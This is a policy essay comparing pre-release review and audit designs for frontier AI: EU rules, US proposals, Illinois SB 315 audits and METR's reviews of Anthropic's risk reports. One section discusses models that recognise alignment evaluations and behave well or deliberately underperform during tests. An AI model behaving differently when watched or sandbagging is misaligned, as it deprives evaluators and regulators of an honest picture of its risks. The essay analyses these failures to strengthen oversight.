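A chatbot that interviews applicants and suggests scores to a recruiter is already high-risk. Letting it send rejections by itself would remove the recruiter's chance to overrule it. That affects the human oversight requirement, so the change is substantial unless the provider planned for it.

A general office assistant is harder to classify. It has never had a conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare with the new one. If its provider adds the ability to plan tasks and use other software, a manager could ask it to fill a vacancy, and it might collect the CVs, rank them and email the rejections. Under Article 25, the employer becomes a provider if it has changed the assistant's intended purpose to a high-risk one, but the manager may never have decided to change it. Schnurr considers the rule poorly suited to systems whose purpose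 emerges from their own behaviour.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could place agents that coordinate linked actions in the high-risk category if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would make it easier to classify the assistant, but would leave open whether its provider or the employer must assess it. The Act also calls for guidelines on substantial modification, which the Commission was still preparing in June 2026.

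Agents can also change their behaviour without an update, through stored memories and feedback from earlier actions. In *AI Agents under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The inventory could also be used to trigger reviews. If the office assistant gained an action that isn't on the list, such as rejecting an applicant, its provider would have to check whether the assistant needs an assessment before the feature is switched on.

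## Review of frontier models before release

The CV sorter may run on a general-purpose model that nobody outside its developer has reviewed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the American think tank CSIS, says the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it but doesn't require a third-party evaluation. Legislators in New York and California included a third-party evaluation requirement in their bills but removed it before the final versions. Illinois kept its requirement, a yearly audit.

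In 2026 the debate moved on from testing models to blocking them. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. The White House had opposed most AI regulation until then, but it now considered some form of government review before release, as CSIS recounts. Several American designs followed, alongside an older European one:

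- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) is voluntary. Providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.
- Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers ask the US government to examine a model before release.
- OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, appeared on the same day.
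- Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would let a government agency act against dangerous models.
- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, relies mostly on audits and assessments but also provides for emergency orders.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a stricter law in November.

| Design | Who tests | Main risks | What counts as failure | Who may block | Time limit |
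|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Provider and, with exceptions, an outside evaluator | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Risk above the level the provider has defined as acceptable | Provider; the Commission has separate powers under the AI Act | None for the evaluator |
| Executive order | Government, if the developer volunteers | Cyberattacks | A classified benchmark decides which models qualify for review | Nobody under the order itself | Up to 30 days |
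| OpenAI's blueprint | A federal centre | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, self-improvement | No pass mark | Nobody | Set by law; if the centre misses it, the developer may release |
| Anthropic's framework | Developer and an outside evaluator | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Any of four violations | An agency, possibly only through a court | None |
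| FRONTIER Act | Developer, with outside auditors or IVOs for larger ones | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Catastrophic risk that outweighs the benefits | Federal government, by emergency order | No routine review before release |
| Amodei's plan | Government or licensed third parties | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, national security | Dangerous capability without matching safeguards | Government, which could also stop training | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

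### Who tests, and for which risks

A company that signs the EU code agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. After a failed search, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for failed searches is realistic, but it makes the duty weakest when evaluators are scarce.

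Anthropic proposes requiring developers to start engaging an outside evaluator within six months after a law is enacted. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions. Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

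OpenAI's blueprint assigns this review to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI already tests models from five developers under voluntary agreements. The blueprint relies on private assessors for periodic reviews. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, would have the government do more of the assessment itself. Khan points out that governments usually license private assessors because they have too many assessments to do themselves. With roughly five frontier developers, a government could assess them all and avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its assessor. It would still need to hire people from those companies, since few others have the expertise.

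The designs also differ in what they test for. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, security agencies are to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities under the executive order. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well on the benchmark, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in it. A cyber benchmark also reveals little about whether a model could help someone design a biological virus.

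A longer list of risks includes some that nobody knows how to measure well. Khan finds no agreed method for evaluating loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems), two of the main risks in OpenAI's blueprint. Khan also notes that the blueprint's definition of safety leaves out discrimination, privacy and fraud, so a frontier model could pass the review and still rank job applicants unfairly.

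### What counts as failing

Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if the developer hadn't published the required documents, or if the evaluator wasn't qualified or independent or had too little time or access. It could also act because of the danger of the model itself, but only if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

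To prevent abuse, the framework suggests that the agency might not be allowed to rely on its own assessment of risk. Under this rule, if government scientists discovered that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the agency would have to wait for the developer or the evaluator to reach the same conclusion. That seems too strict, at least when the government has classified evidence that the evaluator can't see.

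The framework also doesn't require the evaluator to finish its review before a model is released. The evaluator mainly reviews the developer's risk report, which comes out at least every six months, so a new model could be on the market for some time before the next review. This makes the framework less of a barrier to release than Amodei's accompanying essay suggested. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* quotes Amodei as wanting releases "blocked or reversed" if models don't meet high safety standards. The framework's possible penalties do include a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation.

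The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $300 billion and it has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, so the model meets the standard. Under Anthropic's wording, a 1% chance of such a disaster would probably be "significant", whatever the benefits. Regulators also weigh benefits against risks for medicines, but patients accept the risk of a medicine when they take it, and a model could harm people who never used it.

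Amodei's November plan would block a model that crossed a capability threshold without enough safety and security to match. He had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. According to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer.

OpenAI's blueprint does not define what counts as failing the review. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes a commentator who found it unclear what should happen if CAISI concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

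### How much a test result reveals

Even with a clear definition, a test makes mistakes. The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose 5% of new models are unacceptably dangerous, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly fails 10% of the rest. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Pass the test | 10 | 855 | 865 |
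| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 30% of the models that fail are truly unacceptable (40 of 135), compared with about 1.2% of those that pass (10 of 865). Most failed models are acceptable because the test has far more acceptable models to misclassify.

The test is still useful, because it reduces the share of dangerous models among those released from 5% to 1.2%. To do so it prevents 40 dangerous releases and wrongly blocks 95 acceptable models. If H is the average harm from a dangerous release and D the average cost of a wrongful block, the test is worth having if:

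40H > 95D, which means H > 2.4D

This condition is easy to meet when the risk is catastrophic and the delay is a few weeks. A permanent ban does much more harm than a short delay, and a regulator that imposed one after a single failed test would be wrong about 70% of the time. A failed test is therefore a better reason for a short block and a closer examination than for a final decision.

Suppose the 135 failed models take another test with the same error rates, and that the two tests' mistakes are unrelated. About 32 of the 40 unacceptable models fail again, along with 9 or 10 of the 95 acceptable ones. Of the models still blocked, 77% are unacceptable, but the other 8 unacceptable models have passed on the second attempt. If developers could keep resubmitting the same model until it passed, an unacceptable one would have a 49% chance of passing within three attempts (1 − 0.8³). Developers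 should therefore have to explain what they have changed before resubmitting a model.

Passing review doesn't prove that a model is safe, which matters if the model later causes harm and the victims sue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that compliance with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability. This seems right, since a developer usually knows more about its model than the reviewer and should have a reason to keep looking for faults.

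### Models that recognise a test

The 80% figure assumes that a dangerous model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by giving it an opportunity to break a rule.

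A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would in real work. To find out, evaluators would need to know how often it has the same suspicion in real work, and whether its behaviour changes when it does. If it also suspects a test 96% of the time in real work, its good behaviour in the test may be representative. If it rarely does, a pass is much weaker evidence, because the test covers a situation that users will seldom see.

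In the hypothetical example, suppose dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, cutting the detection rate from 80% to 40%. The test then catches 20 dangerous models and misses 30. About 3.4% of the models that pass are unacceptable, nearly three times the earlier share. But the reviewer sees slightly fewer failures and might conclude that models are getting safer.

Capability tests have a related weakness. A model that recognises it is being tested could deliberately do badly, so a low score shows only that the evaluators didn't get the model to perform the task. A high score is more reliable, because a model can't fake a skill it doesn't have.

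More realistic tests would help, but evaluators would have to keep improving them as models got better at recognizing tests. Evaluators could also examine records of a model's real work, but these don't exist until the model is first used. Staged release can provide some of these records before the model is fully released, but they are useful for this review only if someone has the power to stop the next stage.

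### Who may block a release

The executive order doesn't give anyone the power to block a model. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that section 3(c) rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The government nevertheless blocked a model ten days after the order.

On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that barred people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, perhaps because a company can't easily check each user's citizenship. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted (Stratfor,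 *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Anthropic restored its models on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

Observers with very different politics reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only" and reports that the government finished it in early August but declined to publish it. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objects that most laboratory employees lack the security clearances needed to read the rules.

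Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the outcome the worst version of licensing because the government acted after release and without consistent criteria. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as continuing the administration's habit of governing by broad executive discretion.

The episode weakens the argument that the government can't block models if AI law gives it no power to do so. The government used export controls, which Congress had created for another purpose, and developers had no published test to prepare for. A law that stated the grounds for blocking a model, set a deadline and allowed an appeal could be less intrusive than the supposedly voluntary system. But the law would also have to restrict the use of export controls in such cases, or the government could use them whenever a court refused to allow a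 block.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that officials with coercive powers could block models to extract political concessions, and prefers CAISI's voluntary testing. Anthropic's framework includes some protections against this. The agency might have to ask a court to impose the penalty, with a faster procedure or a temporary order if a catastrophe were imminent. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and the developer could challenge a decision through an expedited review. These protections would require officials to defend a decision with evidence, though they wouldn't rule out political motives.

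The FRONTIER Act would leave ordinary release decisions with the developer. The US House text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". An emergency order is best suited to such a danger, such as a model that has escaped its developer's control. But without a routine review before release, the government may not learn of a less obvious danger in time to treat it as an emergency.

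In Europe, an outside evaluator under the code can't veto a release, but the AI Act allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power isn't tied to a review before release, so it is more like recalling an unsafe car than approving a medicine.

A recall can't reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so a power to block such a model has little effect unless it is used before release.

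### Deadlines

A review without a deadline could turn into a ban. The executive order allows up to 30 days for review before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Thirty days may be enough to run an existing benchmark, but probably not to investigate a surprising result and test whether new safeguards fix the problem.

OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline, even because of a shortage of staff or equipment. Khan objects that the rule binds developers least when CAISI is most overloaded. CAISI can't block a release even when it meets the deadline, but missing it means losing the published warning that is supposed to influence the developer.

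Suppose the reviewer in the example could stop a release but finished only 60% of its reviews on time. It would examine 30 of the 50 unacceptable models and catch 24. The other 26 unacceptable models would reach the public, compared with 10 if it finished every review on time. The real result could be worse, because unusually capable models may take longer to test, making their reviews more likely to miss the deadline.

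Under the opposite rule, nothing goes on sale until the reviewer finishes, so an overworked or hostile agency could ban models by doing nothing. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. The default could also depend on the model. A minor update could go ahead if the reviewer was late, while a model that clearly exceeded earlier ones in a dangerous capability would wait for a single extension of, say, 30 days. After that, the agency would have to convince a court that it needed more time.

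More funding would reduce the problem. According to Khan, a draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects the main difficulties to be hiring experts at salaries that compete with industry and paying for secure computing facilities. OpenAI's blueprint would delay the mandatory evaluations until CAISI had enough capacity. The delay is sensible on its own, but the blueprint would also replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress replaced those laws early, developers could be free of state rules before the federal system worked.

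### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The plan had little support outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

Some critics argue that strict rules keep out competitors, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for evaluators and lawyers and withstand a delay of several months more easily than a start-up can. Supporters reply that the proposals apply only to very large developers. Khan accepts that narrow targeting helps, but calls the review a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up tries to join the frontier. A start-up that must release its first frontier model before its money runs out would be especially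 vulnerable to a late review. Government funding for reviews and firm deadlines for reviewers would solve much of this problem.

Khan's other concern is more serious and applies even if no one is kept out. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the frontier developers, partly from measurements those developers supply. Whoever designs the benchmark for self-improvement influences what counts as dangerous, even if the law is neutral. The developers have knowledge the government lacks, so excluding them would make the tests worse. Khan would let them contribute but require published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say.

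A third objection concerns trust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race while calling for everyone to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, and argues that commercial competition makes the risks worse.

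Amodei's plan would bind Anthropic too, but it could still serve the company's interests, since a rule that costs Anthropic money can cost its rivals more. OpenAI's blueprint would leave the release decision with the developer and override state laws. Amodei, by contrast, wants the government to be able to stop training runs, and would let states go further than federal law in most areas. His plan would be an odd choice for a company seeking easy rules for itself. Whatever the motive, Congress can adopt a blocking power that a company proposed without letting that company write the tests.

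### Models at work before their release

A review at release may come too late because developers use their models internally first. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March, and its researchers start using it the next day. The company submits it for a 30-day review on 1 June and releases it on 1 July. By the time the review starts, the model has been in use for three months. During that time, it could have written code for its successor or found weaknesses in the company's security, an employee could have misused it, or someone could have stolen it.

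OpenAI accepts part of this argument. In its blueprint, it says that evaluations triggered by release may not give governments enough visibility, and proposes periodic assessments of internal use, security and progress towards self-improvement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If that continues, a growing share of what a review is supposed to control will happen before the review begins.

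Amodei's plan would require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use. Officials or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh describes this as close to a licence to train. Blocking a training run is much harder to justify in a particular case than blocking a release, because nobody can test the finished model before it is trained. The agency would have to rely on forecasts and on tests of earlier models or partly trained versions. Pausing a run at set points to test the model would give the agency better evidence and would be less burdensome than forbidding the run.

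The plan would also impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help improve the next one. One advantage is that a wait doesn't depend on a test being right. A 90-day wait would leave time for a 30-day review and two months of further work if the review found a problem. But the wait would be hard to enforce, because a model that fixes bugs in a company's general software also speeds up the company's capabilities research, and some safety research makes models more capable.

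Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on a trial basis, during which safety and security teams can still use the new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this far too short, and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, long enough for legislators to react. The actual delay would be shorter if companies used the time for other necessary work.

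The gap between 14 days and 60 is also a reason not to leave such waits to companies. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's separate six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits 90 days alone could lose most of its lead, but a law would delay its American competitors too.

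Only someone inside the company could check that it observed the wait. Amodei wants evaluators, modeled on bank supervisors, to have access similar to an employee's. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and evaluators invited by a company can't. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's present arrangement with METR, but less so of the November plan, which would also let the government block a release.

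## Yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The state doesn't review models before their release. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026).

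The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, a category that depends on training compute and revenue. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. If a developer with a frontier model earns more than $500 million for the first time in 2028, it qualifies on 1 January 2029 and must retain an auditor from 1 April.

The first audit reports may take a while to appear. Other parts of the law take effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) explains, but the duty to have a frontier AI framework starts on the same day as the audit duty. An auditor who began work that day would have no past year of compliance with the framework duty to review. The law also sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

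### What the Illinois auditor checks

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act. In the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, that section requires a large frontier developer to:

- publish a framework on ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal use, and follow it;
- review the framework at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days;
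- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, including summaries of its risk assessments;
- send the state summaries of the risks from internal use;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The audit doesn't cover the duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in Section 15. The auditor would still look at how the company handles incidents, since the framework must describe that. But a company could follow its internal procedure and never tell the state, and the auditor wouldn't have to mention it. The gap may be a drafting mistake, because elsewhere the act lets the state accept compliance with a federal regime instead only if the federal rules require audits that cover incident reporting.

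The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have developed such standards over decades, but no equivalent exists for frontier model safety, so the first auditors will largely have to choose their own methods. Auditors must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

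The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. To protect its secrets, it can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and sign a confidentiality agreement, and it can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are understandable, since the files may describe how to get around a model's safeguards. But an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to support a finding later, and a second auditor will have even more trouble checking it.

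At the end of the audit, the auditor writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied. The report must describe any material deviations, explain the reasons for them and recommend improvements where appropriate. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them enough authority. The auditor must explain the methods and kinds of information used for the report, list everyone who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

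The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It decides what to redact. It may do so to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the act entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions. An official who suspected that a redaction hid a serious finding would probably need an investigation or a lawsuit to find out.

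A bad report does not itself carry a penalty, but a company may be fined for the conduct the report describes. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and breaking the company's own framework. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the duty covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

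### Following a framework and having a good one

In a compliance audit, an auditor checks whether a company did what its framework and the law require. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low. Illinois mainly requires compliance audits.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, to add safeguards if the model scores above 80%, and to have the head of safety approve the results before extensive internal use. The auditor obtains a list of the year's models, the test logs and the approvals, and compares the dates. One model went into use across the company on 3 March, but the head of safety did not approve its results until 17 March. This deviates from the framework, so the auditor asks why it happened and decides whether it is material.

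Another model scored 79% and had no extra safeguards, which complies with the framework because it requires them only from 80%. An adequacy assessor would want to know the reason for the 80% threshold, whether the test resembles what a would-be attacker needs, and how much the score would change with better prompts. A threshold of 60% might have been safer, but the compliance auditor has no duty to consider that.

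Compliance is easier to audit than adequacy. Two competent auditors with the same records should agree that an approval came two weeks late, but they might disagree about whether 80% is the right threshold. Assessing adequacy also requires a judgement about acceptable risk, which voters may not want to leave to a private firm. Somebody has to check compliance in any case, because even a good framework protects nobody if the company ignores it.

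The drawback is that a company can make its audit easier by promising less. Because Illinois can fine a company for breaking its own framework, a developer that promises to investigate every security alert within 24 hours takes on more legal risk than one that promises to do so "promptly". A developer can also change its framework. If the developer in the example raised its threshold from 80% to 90% on 1 June, it could release a model that scored 85% two weeks later and publish the change and its justification by 1 July. The auditor might object that the old published version had been misleading in the meantime, but the company would otherwise have complied.

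Because of the ban on misleading statements, auditors still have to assess adequacy in some cases. If a developer publicly claims that its safeguards make a biological attack very unlikely, the auditor has to consider whether the claim is materially misleading, and so whether the evidence supports it. But the ban doesn't cover good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise developers to publish fewer claims.

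A New York bill takes much the same approach. Under the New York State Senate's text, a "third party verifier" would check whether a developer complied with its own framework. The federal FRONTIER Act would add a separate adequacy assessment for the biggest companies.

### The two reviews in the FRONTIER Act

The bill would require large frontier developers to have a yearly compliance audit. The wording of this requirement closely follows the Illinois law, but the auditor would check only whether the company complied with its own framework. Very large frontier developers would also have to hire a federally licensed private review body, which the bill calls an IVO. The IVO would continuously assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate.

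| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the company substantially complied with Section 10, including its framework? | Has the company substantially complied with its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
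| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| First recipient of the report | The company | The company | The company and the Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The difference in access could matter a lot. The Illinois law doesn't mention interviews or use of the company's systems, so a developer could argue that an auditor is entitled only to documents. The federal text from the US House of Representatives explicitly includes access to staff and systems. Security limits on an IVO's access would have to be narrowly tailored, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on access in its report. Illinois has no such requirement, though a careful auditor could mention the limits when explaining the methods.

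Because the bill's penalties would accrue daily, a violation that continued for a year could cost $365 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill partly because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. As models changed, IVOs could update their methods without Congress passing a new law each time, which is an advantage in such a fast-moving field. But because the bill weighs catastrophic risk against benefits, an IVO would also have to estimate a model's benefits, and expertise in biological weapons or software security is little help with that.

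If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Illinois's SB 315 gives no one a comparable power. Its auditor reports to the company, which has up to 30 days to publish.

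The bill would probably end the Illinois audit. It would ban state audit requirements, and its sponsors' summary lists SB 315 as one of the laws the ban targets. MLex reported in September that the bill hadn't advanced.

### How access limits the conclusion

With documents and interviews, an auditor can compare a company's promises with its records and with what its staff remember. Even this has gaps, because nobody has time to check everything. Suppose a developer made 200 decisions under its framework in a year and broke the framework in 10 of them. If the auditor picks 20 decisions at random, the chance of missing all 10 violations is:

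C(190, 20) ÷ C(200, 20) ≈ 0.34

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Checking 60 decisions instead of 20 reduces the chance to below 3%. But this works only if the auditor draws the sample from a complete list. If the company picks the files, or leaves its most awkward decisions off the list, the auditor could check 60 decisions and find nothing.

Query access lets the auditor send requests to the model and read the answers, so the auditor no longer has to take the company's word for its test results. A clean result still has limits. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

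(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an auditor tries 3,000 times to get a dangerous answer from a model and never succeeds, the rate of dangerous answers is probably below 0.1%. If users sent 10 million similar requests a month, that could still mean up to 10,000 dangerous answers. The estimate applies only to the kind of request the auditor tried, and a determined attacker will look for other kinds. A model that detects a test may also answer differently in ordinary use.

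The auditor also needs to know which version of the model was tested. A company might test a model with every safeguard switched on, while its own researchers use a version with fewer. Testing both versions would show how much of the safety comes from the safeguards and how much from the model itself.

An auditor with access to the model's weights (its parameters) and internal activity can run more thorough tests. The auditor could retrain a copy to stop it refusing requests, which would show what a thief could do with a stolen model. The auditor could also check that the model supplied for the audit matches the one customers use, or look for internal signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. These tests can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss, but they can't prove that a model has no dangerous ability or hidden aim, because researchers still can't fully explain what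 a large model's internal activity means.

Yearly audits don't show how a company behaves after the auditors leave. An evaluator who works on site could notice that a safety test is running late, hear staff argue about whether to release the model anyway, and ask for the logs that afternoon. A continuing presence is also the best way to monitor the company's internal use of a model, which may begin months before release. However, evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their view of what is normal.

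### Assurance levels

Under the Illinois law, one auditor could write "substantially complied" after three days in a reading room and another after three months of testing. Readers would have to work out the difference from the methods section, if enough of it was left unredacted. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

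Level 1 is a time-limited audit of one system, with limited access, similar to the outside tests that leading developers already commission. The auditor can find mistakes and exaggerated claims in the evidence they see, but can't rule out problems in other systems, later changes or evidence the company held back.

The second and third levels give auditors deeper access and rely less on the company's own statements. An auditor who can examine the wider organisation is more likely to notice that practice differs from policy, or that a document is missing. A company determined to hide something might still succeed, though each level would make that harder. AVERI recommended Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

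Level 4 means continuous verification that can withstand deliberate deception. AVERI considers it strict enough to support an international treaty. In principle, it could rule out a significant lie by the company. It would not show that the company's models were safe, because a company can be completely honest about a model that nobody understands well.

SB 315 doesn't set a level of assurance for audits. Its access rule may be broad enough for a fairly deep audit, but nothing in the act clearly stops a company from choosing an auditor who prefers a shallow one. Requiring auditors to state their level of assurance would be an easy improvement.

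### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's published arguments that its models pose little catastrophic risk. These voluntary reviews are the best available example of an adequacy assessment.

One of these reviews concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) drew on Anthropic's report, the system card describing the model's tests, outside research, its own estimate of the length of software tasks the model could complete, and early results from several unreleased evaluations. Anthropic also provided non-public evidence, including a version of its report with extra passages. METR's access was mostly to documents, supplemented by tests of the model.

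METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the risk from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research and development in any field was very low. It concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the claim, not that the claim was false. Anthropic was expected to change the public report, and METR (2026) promised another review if the changes materially affected its opinion. Yearly audits don't automatically include this process of revision and further review.

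Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, was 186 pages long and covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. On 20 October METR published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might pursue aims its developer didn't intend and the consequences could be severe. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment was low as of July 2026.

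METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

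METR remained unsure because it wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If evaluators would probably reach the same answer whether the risk was low or moderate, their answer is weak evidence for either. More documents of the same kind might not have helped, since the problem was partly in the methods.

An Illinois auditor looking at the same material could have reported only that Anthropic had assessed the risk and published its findings, as its framework required, without telling readers how weak the argument was. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have had to list the deficiencies and recommend corrections, and a federal official would have received the list at the same time as the company.

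The withheld examples are a good argument for giving auditors unredacted material. Someone who read only the public version would have thought too highly of the monitoring. METR could correct that impression in general terms without revealing the examples, and a legal audit report could do the same. An auditor should at least have to state whether the redactions make the company look better or worse.

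METR's conclusion may not hold for the next model, because it depends on a model being unable to do enough damage. METR published its review about three months after the date Anthropic's claim applied to. With a yearly audit the gap could be much longer, so a significantly more capable model should trigger a new assessment.

### Evaluators inside the company

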